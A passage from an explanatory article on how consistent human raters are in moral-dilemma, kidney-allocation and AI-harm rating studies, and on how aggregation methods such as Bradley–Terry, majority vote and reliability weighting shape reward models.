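Boerstler and colleagues give 10–18% as the overall range for controversial pairs, but their results for the individual pairs run only from 10% to 14%. They counted a pair as controversial if fewer than 75% of all answers favoured the same patient, so these pairs divided people almost by definition.

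The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. In both kidney studies, someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is counted as changing her answer 20% of the time, but two of her ten answers drawn at random differ 36% of the time. The kidney figures are therefore closer to the error rate e than to retest disagreement, and using 14% as retest disagreement in the baseline calculation would underestimate the expected disagreement between formats.

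When there are few repeats, counting how often a person departs from her usual answer also understates how inconsistent she is, because her usual answer is whichever one she happened to give more often. Someone who answers one pair six times by flipping a coin will depart from her usual answer only about 34% of the time on average, although her real error rate is 50%. Many participants in the larger kidney study saw each repeated pair only six or eight times.

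Both studies probably overstate how consistent a typical panel would be, because people who keep coming back and stay alert are probably more careful than those who drop out. Keswani and colleagues were left with 404 of their 1,410 recruits after dropouts and failed attention checks. Boerstler and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than half the questions.

In the ratings study, 49% of scores changed between the first two sessions, and the correlation between the two sets averaged 0.66. Psychologists often treat 0.7 as adequate, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this is only a convention. They point out that about one person in seven would rate a dilemma on one side of the midpoint one week and on the other side the next. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by an average of 3.6 points, so these weren't small changes. More than half of participants (54%) crossed the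 midpoint on at least one of the six dilemmas, so removing a few unreliable people wouldn't have solved the problem.

People who compared AI answers preferred the same one again in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". This difference is plausible, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance. Raters could also say that the answers were about the same, so some of the other 24 cases may be changes to a tie rather than reversals. The researchers still kept only the strong preferences for training and testing their reward model.

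### Changed views and noise

A rater who changes her answer between sessions may have made an error or changed her mind. A third session helps distinguish the two. If her errors are random and her view stays the same, half of the answers that changed between the first and second sessions will change back in the third, whatever the error rate. If she has changed her mind and makes few errors, nearly all of the new answers will stay the same in the third.

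Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign of lasting change. If someone's rating of a dilemma crossed the midpoint of the scale between the first and second sessions, the odds that it would cross again before the third were about five times higher than if it had not. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about 19% of these crossings. These self-reports also suggest little lasting change, but they are weak evidence on their own because people don't always know why they answered as they did.

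Keswani and colleagues tried to separate changed views from noise by analysing more than the answers to repeated questions. They fit a simple statistical rule to each person's 60 answers in a session to describe how that person weighed the patients' eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. They then used the rules from different sessions to predict answers to 10,000 random pairs, and measured how well the predictions agreed with a version of kappa. Finally, they split people at the median on how steady their repeated answers were, and again on how steady their rules were.

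| Repeated answers | Fitted rule | People | How the rule developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Began simple and relied more and more on the most important feature |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | Became simpler in the same way, from a more complex start |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Used many features, with weights that shifted between sessions |

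The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady rules look most like people whose views stayed the same. The 49 with steady answers but changing rules look most like people whose views shifted.

The largest group, of 153 people, is the hardest to interpret, because a rule fitted to only 60 answers will vary if the answers are noisy. Someone with fixed views who often makes slips could easily end up in it. If noise affected both measures, we would expect them to correlate strongly, as they do (0.65).

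Boerstler and colleagues partly address this by simulating raters who followed one fixed rule perfectly. In their larger study, models fitted to different sessions from these simulated raters still agreed on only 88.6% of possible pairs, compared with 79.6% for real people. They take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated raters made no errors, while the real ones departed from their usual answer on about one in seven of the controversial repeats. A fairer check would give the simulated raters the same error rate.

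The time between sessions gives somewhat better evidence of real change. If people's rules differed only because of random error, it shouldn't matter whether two sessions were two days apart or eight. Keswani and colleagues found that the rules agreed slightly less as the gap grew (ρ = −0.12), which suggests that some people's views drifted a little.

The researchers also tested how well AI models could predict people's answers. For each person, they trained two small neural networks on 80% of that person's answers and tested them on the rest. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. One of the small networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both, and the other showed a similar pattern. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, but GPT-2 predicted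 every group less accurately than the small networks did.

A model can represent someone's views correctly and still have higher prediction error because that person answers inconsistently. If a hospital rater goes against her own view in 10% of comparisons, a model that represents her view perfectly will still mispredict 10% of her answers. Its 90% accuracy can exceed the 82% rate at which she repeats her own earlier answers, because either of her two answers can go against her view.

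Keswani and colleagues also trained one of the small networks on a single session and tested it on the later ones. For people who were unsteady on both measures, prediction error rose with the number of questions they had answered since training. The rise was clear for three of the four training sessions and borderline for the other (p = 0.06). Slips made at a constant rate would have added the same error throughout, so these people seem to have changed how they answered. We can't tell from the choices alone whether they had thought more carefully about the patients or had grown tired.

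## Finding the source of inconsistency and disagreement

Once the hospital knows how often its raters change their answers, it needs to find out why. A rater may give a schedule a 2 on Monday and a 6 on Thursday because they have no view about it or because they misread it. The hospital should drop the question in the first case and rewrite it in the second. When two raters disagree, giving the same schedule a 3 and a 6, they may use the scale differently, understand the question differently, or care about different things.

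### Six sources and their signs

Ghafouri and colleagues, who study the ratings that developers use to train language models, point out that people often answer only because the task requires it. Psychologists call these answers non-attitudes. Philip Converse described them in 1964, after finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. A person may also form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out at the time, or misread the task.

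| Source | Sign | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | A rater's answers to the same question jump around, even when it gives her little to care about | Drop the question or offer "no opinion" |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Her answers change with the wording or the format | Ask about each consideration separately |
| Misreading | Her answer makes no sense for the question | Rewrite the instructions |
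| Scale use | One rater scores higher, lower or more extremely throughout, but in the same order | Adjust for each rater's average and spread |
| Different readings of the criterion | Each rater is steady, and they agree more once the hospital defines its terms | Define the criterion |
| Different priorities | Each rater is steady, and they still disagree about schedules that involve a trade-off | Record a real disagreement |

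Repeating a question can't distinguish a missing opinion from one formed on the spot, because answers may change in both cases. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also asking it in different words. Changing the format also helps. A hospital rater who scores S higher every time she sees the schedules separately, but chooses J every time she sees them together, has an opinion that depends on the format rather than answering at random.

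Opinions formed on the spot can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues think that if someone chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They object to training on choices that depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the options.

A rater can misunderstand a criterion and still answer consistently, so repeating scenarios doesn't show whether raters interpret the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the task, and replacing broad criteria such as quality with narrower ones such as accuracy. If two raters' scores move closer together when the hospital asks whether a schedule is "good for patients" instead of just "good", they had probably interpreted "good" differently.

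### Similar questions with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were.

The researchers used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

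These rates are hard to interpret because of how they are defined. The researchers chose a cutoff of 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's own scores. If those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of pairs will differ by more than one standard deviation, whether the typical difference is large or small.

Similar requests also don't always deserve similar scores. The software found seven pairs of similar requests in PluriHarms, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them, one request was more harmful than the other. In one of these four pairs, one request asked how a school records and shares grades, and the other asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Their average scores were 28.4 and 51.1, and the researchers agreed that the request for personal details was worse.

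The researchers' detailed counts cover 673 cases in which one person rated both requests in a pair. In 219 of these, the scores were more than 15 points apart. In 106 of those, the rater gave the higher score to the request that the researchers also considered more harmful, so nearly half of the large differences were sensible responses to a difference between the requests.

PRISM has a similar problem. The researchers found 136 pairs of similar items with scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of these pairs had identical prompts and answers.

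The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test:

| What both requests were about | Average scores | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

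More than a fifth of raters changed their score for the app requests by over 30 points, yet the averages barely differed. Some raters must have raised their scores while others lowered theirs, which looks more like unsettled opinions or mistakes than a shared reaction to the wording.

Raters' scores tended to move in the same direction between the two reactor requests, and one rater gave scores of 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to the technical wording. However, one request was about raising reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other was about maximizing power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Someone could reasonably find the aim of producing more power a little less sinister, but that would hardly justify a difference of 100 points.

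### The 44 repeated ratings

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. This left 44 pairs, whose ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, or 35 on average. The researchers then judged what had probably caused each difference.

| Likely cause | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
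| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

A rater may reasonably think the answer about Kanye West is balanced on one day and evasive on another. One person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, which is much harder to justify by different readings of the text.

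The percentages don't measure how common these problems are, because the researchers included only repeats that differed by at least 15 points. We therefore can't tell how many people gave steady answers to the same kinds of question. The sample is also small enough for one person to noticeably affect the percentages. For example, one person's three scores for the same greeting make three pairs, all with differences of at least 40 points.

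The classification also partly assumes its own result. To decide whether a rater had no real opinion, the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange. They thought nobody could hold one about a greeting, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 generic exchanges in the "no real opinion" category. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a missing opinion and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

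The same exchange may also appear in different contexts. A polite thank-you may be fine in one conversation and odd in another. The same reply could also look better or worse if the rater could see other answers alongside it.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of requests. For this analysis, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by type of harm and calculated the variance of each person's scores within a group. They then divided it by the variance expected for the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. For example, a rater whose scores have a variance of 300 within a group and 600 in random sets has a ratio of 0.5.

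On average, raters had ratios below 1, so most people scored requests about the same type of harm more alike than requests in general. The ratios also varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters to remove.

This measure never compares two answers to the same question, and it can make careful raters look inconsistent. Suppose one request about weapons asks how a museum preserves its cannons, and another asks how to build a bomb. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 will look less consistent than one who scores both 80, even if the first rater would give the same scores tomorrow.

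To see how removing raters affects labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and labelled it harmful or not by majority, with a cut-off of 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the label changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 (7%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure of 18.6% matches only the two counts combined, so removing the less consistent half seems to have changed about one label in nine rather than nearly one in five.

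Even one in nine could matter for a safety system, but removing any half of the raters would flip some labels when the vote is close. A fairer test would compare this result with the effect of removing a random half of the raters.

Removing the less consistent half of raters also changes whose views count, because that half gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters alike gives too much weight to unstable, permissive judgements. But people who look for the harmless requests within a dangerous topic will also have lower averages and more varied scores. Removing them would make the labels stricter without making them more reliable.

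Demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so removing the less consistent raters wouldn't necessarily exclude any particular social group, though it could still exclude a point of view. The researchers say it is still an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

### Could it just be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. The PluriHarms ratings came only from people who had passed attention checks, and those people also gave sensible scores to clear-cut requests. If inattention had caused their mistakes, those mistakes shouldn't have appeared mainly in pairs with different wording. In PRISM, the apparent cause of the inconsistency also depended on the content. Generic exchanges seemed to produce non-attitudes, while questions about values seemed to produce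 mostly opinions formed on the spot.

The PRISM argument is weak because the researchers used the content to decide the cause. The PluriHarms argument is better. A rater who clicks at random should be as inconsistent about Goldman Sachs as about a reactor, but large differences were far less common for Goldman Sachs (5.0% against 24.2%), so random clicking can't explain most of the large differences on the technical requests.

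Partial inattention is harder to rule out. Someone who skims can still tell that a question about an executive's degree is harmless, but judging a technical request takes closer reading. A lack of knowledge would produce the same pattern, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters may not know enough about reactors to judge the danger. The hospital could test both explanations by asking some raters to summarize a schedule before they score it and giving others a short explanation of the technical terms.

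### Splitting a score into four parts

A panel that scores some schedules twice can estimate how much of its disagreement comes from scale use, how much from stable differences of opinion and how much from noise. The method treats each score as a sum:

rating = item mean + rater level + rater-by-item pattern + occasion noise

The item mean is the average score that raters would give the schedule. The rater level is how far a rater generally scores above or below other raters. The pattern is how much she likes or dislikes this schedule in particular, after allowing for her level. The noise is whatever would change if she scored it again.

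Suppose a schedule with a broken promise has a mean rating of 4. One rater, whose scores are usually 0.8 higher than other people's, dislikes broken promises and marks this schedule down by 1.5. That day, she also happens to score it 0.3 lower than she normally would. Her rating is 4 + 0.8 − 1.5 − 0.3 = 3.

The hospital can't observe these parts in a single score, but it can estimate how much each varies across the panel. Suppose different raters' scores for the same schedule have a variance of 1.8. This total includes differences in level, differences in pattern and noise.

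To find the variance in level, the hospital averages each rater's scores over all the schedules and measures how much those averages vary. Suppose this gives 0.6. (With only a few schedules, some pattern and noise would remain in the averages, so the hospital would have to subtract a correction.)

When a rater scores the same schedule twice, the item mean, her level and her pattern stay the same, so the two scores differ only because of noise. Both scores contain noise, which means that the average squared difference is twice the noise variance. If that average is 0.8, the noise variance is 0.8/2 = 0.4. The pattern variance is what remains:

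1.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8

A third of the variance between raters therefore comes from level, 44% from pattern and 22% from noise. The differences in level matter only if the hospital uses a cut-off, since they don't change how any rater ranks the scenarios.

The pattern estimate depends heavily on the repeats. If raters remember and copy their earlier scores, the noise estimate will be too low and the pattern estimate too high. If the average squared difference without this copying were 1.2, the noise variance would be 0.6 and the pattern variance would fall to 0.6.

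The pattern also reflects more than a rater's priorities. Suppose one rater scores three schedules 1, 4 and 7, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. They have the same average and rank the schedules in the same order, but the calculation will find a difference in pattern because the first rater uses more of the scale. Dividing each rater's deviations from her own average by her standard deviation removes this difference, but it doesn't remove consistent differences in how raters understand the question, which also affect the pattern.

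PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it can't separate pattern from noise in this way. But *PluriHarms* reports that raters' characteristics, such as their education and their experience of toxic behaviour, help explain which requests they disagree about. This is some evidence that people have stable patterns, because random noise wouldn't depend on raters' characteristics.

### Looking for priorities

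To find out whether a rater's pattern reflects her priorities, the hospital has to vary waiting and promises independently, using schedules with long and short waits, both with and without broken promises. If shorter waits always come with more broken promises, a rater who likes those schedules may care a lot about waiting or very little about promises, and the hospital can't tell from her answers which is true.

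Keswani and colleagues followed this principle in their kidney surveys. Outside the repeated pairs and attention checks, they drew each patient's features independently at random before fitting a rule to each person's choices. For the hospital, a similar rule would be:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a × (extra days saved) + b × (extra broken promises)

P is the chance that the rater chooses J over S. If a is 0.05 and b is −1.2, J's 30 extra days add 1.5 and its broken promise subtracts 1.2. The total is 0.3, which makes P about 57%. This rater treats one broken promise as equal to 24 days of waiting (1.2 divided by 0.05).

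This trade-off is easier to compare between people than the raw weights are. A second rater, with weights of 0.025 and −0.6, also treats a promise as equal to 24 days. She differs from the first only in following her priorities less consistently, so she chooses J only 54% of the time. A third rater, with weights of 0.05 and −2.4, has different priorities. She treats a promise as equal to 48 days and chooses J 29% of the time.

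The hospital should also check that the weights predict choices it didn't use to estimate them. Keswani and colleagues had related evidence that their weights were meaningful. They estimated each person's weights from the pairs that appeared only once, and found that people changed their answers to the repeated pairs more often when those weights gave the two patients similar scores.

### Where fixed weights fail

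A rule that predicts someone's choices well may still misdescribe how they made them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Participants first discussed which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their reasons.

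Half of the participants gave a feature different importance at different values, for example by using thresholds. Three participants considered only whether a patient had dependents, so one child counted as much as three. A rule with a fixed weight per child can't represent this, because it counts three children three times as much as one.

Others ignored small differences. One participant set aside a two-year difference in time on the waiting list and decided by how many years of life each patient would gain. This is a reasonable way to simplify a hard choice, but it can produce circular answers. This can happen, for example, if someone chooses the patient who would gain more years of life when waiting times differ by less than three years, and otherwise chooses the patient who has waited longer.

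| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 10 |

She chooses A over B and B over C because the waiting times in each pair are within three years of each other. But C has waited four years longer than A, so she chooses C over A. Her answers are circular even though she followed her rule correctly, and a method that assumes fixed weights would treat some of them as errors.

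The importance of one feature can also depend on another. Two participants said that dependents matter only if the children or the patient is young. Another gave more weight to waiting time in the third pair than in the second because the third pair's patients were more alike in other ways.

Some people compared patients by adding up points, which is fairly close to using fixed weights. Others decided a difficult case by one prominent feature. One of them described years of life gained as the top priority and considered dependents only if the patients would gain a similar number of years.

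The reasons also revealed differences that choices alone would hide. Some participants cared about waiting time because it showed how urgently a patient needed a kidney, some because it showed how long the patient had suffered, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. Their survey answers might give waiting time the same weight. But if better dialysis made waiting safer, someone who cared about urgency might give waiting time less weight, while someone who cared about taking turns would not.

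Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining themselves. One had dismissed working hours but began to take them into account as a sign of the patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six participants expressed doubt about their judgements. Modelling these people with a fixed set of weights would overstate how settled their views were.

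Asking people for reasons can change the opinion the researcher wants to measure, and people may not know what influenced them. Some participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The hospital could collect choices first, then ask for reasons, then repeat a few of the choices to see whether giving reasons had changed them.

Fixed weights can still be useful despite these findings. When participants saw five descriptions of ways to decide, many said that weighting features and adding them up was closest to their own approach, although they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. The interviews show what a fixed-weight rule can miss, but with only 20 people and three pairs each, they don't show how often it would predict the wrong choice.

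### How the format hides or reveals disagreement

Suppose one hospital rater puts 70% of her concern on waiting (w = 0.7) and another puts 30% on it (w = 0.3). As in the earlier formula, each can use only a fifth of the waiting figure when she sees one schedule (k = 0.2) and all of it when she sees both (k = 1).

| Rater | J, seen alone | S, seen alone | J, seen with S | S, seen with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
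| w = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| w = 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Both raters favour S when they score the schedules separately. When they compare the schedules, the rater who cares more about waiting switches to J and the other stays with S. A hospital that used only separate ratings could conclude that its raters agree, when they agree only because neither can make much use of the waiting figures.

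The disagreement also appears in the separate scores, but it is smaller. S leads by about 0.10 for one rater and 0.38 for the other, a difference of 0.29. In joint evaluation, one rater favors J by 0.24 and the other favors S by 0.24, a difference of 0.48. Variance depends on squared differences, so separate scores would have only about 36% as much pattern variance as joint scores (0.288² divided by 0.48²). If the noise is the same in both formats, the difference in priorities will be harder to detect in the separate scores.

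Separate evaluation can also make people with the same priorities disagree. Suppose two raters both have a w of 0.7, but one manages the waiting list and can use the whole figure without a comparison. She scores J higher, and the other scores S higher. They differ only in what they know, so both choose J once they see the two schedules together.

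## Combining answers from raters with different priorities

The hospital's raters may want different things, even when they have all understood the question and answered carefully. If the hospital needs a single score or ranking, it has to combine their answers, and the method it uses can determine which schedule ranks first.

### Averages and majorities

Suppose three raters score two schedules, A and B. One gives A a 7 and B a 1. The other two each give A a 3 and B a 4. A has the higher average, 4.33 to 3, but two of the three raters prefer B. As in the earlier example with ten raters, averaging and majority vote disagree because only the average reflects how far apart each rater's two scores are.

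Whether A should win depends partly on why one rater's two scores are so far apart. She may care far more about the difference than the other raters do, or she may care about as much but use only the ends of the scale. She would write a 7 and a 1 in either case, so we can't tell from the scores which is true.

Her scores for other schedules help a little. If nearly all of them are 1s and 7s, she probably uses the extremes out of habit. If most are between 3 and 5, this pair probably matters to her more than most. But her scores only show how the pair compares with her other judgements. Someone who cares intensely about every schedule gives the same scores as someone who exaggerates about every schedule, however many scores the hospital collects.

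To correct for differences in how raters use the scale, the hospital can standardise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by her standard deviation. With only two schedules, this gives every rater a 1 for her favourite and a −1 for the other. The calculation is then equivalent to a majority vote, which B wins.

With more schedules, standardising keeps the relative sizes of each rater's gaps but removes any real information in her average or spread. A rater who gives four schedules 1, 1, 7 and 7 because broken promises horrify her gets the same standardised scores as one who gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5 because she mildly dislikes broken promises. A rater who finds every schedule unacceptable can get the same standardised scores as one who would accept them all. Standardising can also magnify mistakes. If a rater gives 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the 5 was a mistake, it is scored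 as 1.7 standard deviations above her average.

Raters do seem to use scales differently in practice. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, examined HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings of language models' answers. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers grouped the ratings by position in each item's list. Three of the six positions had higher average scores with less spread, and two others had larger score gaps between paired answers. One position may contain several people's ratings, so this is only indirect evidence about individuals.

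Some differences between raters' average scores may reflect differences of opinion. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers. They estimated that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Men may use the scale differently, or they may find less to object to. Standardising each person's scores would tend to erase the difference in either case.

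### Fitting one score to everyone

When raters compare options instead of scoring them, developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score, r, and predicts choices from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. To fit the model, a developer adjusts the scores until they make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

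The model assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality and that disagreement is noise. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, the model scores A 1 point higher than B. The gap is the same whether every rater chooses A 73% of the time or 73% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what the model does in the second case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater was or which criterion she had in mind. They proved that fitting one score per option to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of raters who choose it over each of the other options.

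The reason lies in how the model fits. At the best fit without any penalty on large scores, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

sum of P(A beats X) = sum of the shares of raters who choose A over X

Both sums run over every other option X. If A's predicted total were too low, raising A's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the option with more actual wins must get the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality between predicted and actual totals back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

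The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, because an option that always wins would otherwise have no finite best score. The result covers the order of the scores but not the gaps between them.

Real reward models don't meet these conditions. They learn from a limited number of comparisons, and the same network scores every answer, so changing one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model limited to fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. The Borda result is therefore a guide to the standard method's target, and a particular reward model may depart from it.

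### How a third option decides between two

Suppose 60% of raters rank three schedules A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows what share of raters choose each schedule over each of the others.

| Schedule | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

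Most raters prefer A to B and A to C, but B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each option as tying with itself, which changes the averages but not their order.) If A's fitted score is 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's is about −1.24, so the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of raters choose A over B.

If the hospital drops C, A's average stays at 0.6 and B's falls to 0.4, so A comes first even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Which of the two wins therefore depends on which schedules the hospital chooses to compare.

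Whether A or B leads also depends on how often C appears. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the result for pairs that a developer draws unevenly, in which opponents that appear more often count for more. Under that version, B leads when C makes up more than a fifth of the schedules drawn, and A leads when it makes up less.

Near copies have the same effect. Suppose the hospital adds three schedules that differ from A only in their wording, and raters split evenly among the four versions. Each version of A now averages 0.54 and B averages 0.52, so A ranks above B. This is a practical problem for language models, which often produce many rewordings of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone still has to define which answers count as similar.

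Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their rankings. If the 60% pretend to rank schedule A first, C second and B third, B's average falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A has the highest average.

We can't tell from the comparisons whether B deserves to win. Suppose the 60% would score A, B and C at 7, 6 and 1, and the 40% would score them at 1, 7 and 5. B then has a higher average than A, 6.4 to 4.6. If the 60% would instead score them at 7, 2 and 1, and the 40% at 2, 4 and 3, A leads B by 5.0 to 2.8. Both sets of scores produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average utility (how good each option is for people, on average) from comparisons with hidden context.

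Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If, using invented numbers, 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it is worth 1.2 points per user on average. But when users compare answers with and without the information, 80% still prefer the answer without it.

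The standard method ranks options by average utility in some circumstances, such as when the differences between raters are random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every option. This assumption may be reasonable for differences caused by slips and moods, but it is less plausible in the hospital example, where raters who care about promises will mark down the schedules that break them.

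### Taking a majority vote

The hospital could take a majority vote on each pair before it fits a model. A beats both B and C, so A would come first. Halpern and colleagues say that many developers pool answers this way, and that doing so ranks options by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). If the hospital instead fits the model to everyone's individual choices, the same answers put B first.

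Voting limits the influence of a rater who exaggerates, but hides how divided the raters were. Huang and colleagues object that a 3–2 vote produces the same label as a 5–0 vote. With few raters, the vote may also not reflect a real majority view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* studied hate-speech labels from three people per post, and its 2026 analysis acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from a difference in values or from one person misreading the post.

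Ali and colleagues tested several ways of pooling ratings. They trained seven language models on toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table shows the average change in the toxicity of the models' answers compared with no DPO training.

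| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority | −0.158 |
| Kept only one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The researchers emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. But keeping every rating also gives the model more training data, while requiring unanimity leaves very little, since raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers don't report controlling for the amount of data. Averaging is a fairer comparison with voting because both produce at most one label per answer, and averaging still did clearly better. Majority voting did little better than keeping one person's rating, which is less surprising because with about three raters and a five-point scale, there may often be no clear majority.

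A less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent its raters better. If some raters thought the answers were already acceptable, a method that ignored them might reduce toxicity further. The experiment is good evidence that pooling affects a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about which method is fair.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank the schedules A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but no schedule beats both of the others. One solution is a lottery that gives each schedule a one-in-three chance. More generally, a "maximal lottery" sets the chances so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a vote.

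Lotteries have a theoretical advantage when developers care about average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, so a method with a distortion of 2 delivers half of what was possible. The parameter η measures how reliably raters choose the option they value more. Halpern and colleagues report that when η is large, the standard method's worst-case distortion is at least about η, while a maximal lottery's is at most about η/2. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a lower worst-case distortion than that of a maximal lottery. These results describe only worst cases. A hospital may also reasonably object to choosing its schedule by chance.

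### Giving some raters more weight

When a hospital pools its raters' choices, it could give more weight to raters who answer consistently. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, asked ten people what a robot should do in 1,800 everyday scenes, and repeated 20 scenes without telling them. When the researchers averaged an AI model's accuracy across the ten people, they gave more weight to those who answered the repeated scenes more consistently. They used the weights only to evaluate models, not to pool people's choices.

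Huang and colleagues estimate raters' reliability without repeating any questions. They start with a guess about the true answer to each comparison and estimate how often each rater gives that answer. They then use those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeat both steps until the results settle. During training, comparisons on which reliable raters agree get more weight.

They tested the method on 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, one language model's answers beat a GPT-4 model's 43.7% of the time after ordinary DPO training and 46.6% with the new method. Removing the comparisons that raters had felt least confident about gave 45.2%, roughly half the gain. The new method seems to help in many settings, but with a different language model it lowered the win rate slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

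The main objection to this method is that it assumes each comparison has one true answer. Huang and colleagues say they intend it as a statistical tool for combining diverse answers, not as a claim that only one answer is correct. In practice, though, the answers of a perfectly consistent rater who puts promises first would count for less if most other raters put waiting first.

Weighting raters by how consistently they answer repeated questions avoids that problem but can give too little influence to people who find a question hard. Suppose 55 of 100 raters choose S and 45 choose J. Those who choose S feel torn and give the same answer to a repeated question 60% of the time. Those who choose J follow a simple rule and repeat their answer 90% of the time. If the hospital uses these rates as weights, S gets 33 votes and J gets 40.5, so J wins with fewer supporters. This concern is realistic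 because many of the people with unsteady answers in the kidney surveys were weighing many features of each patient.

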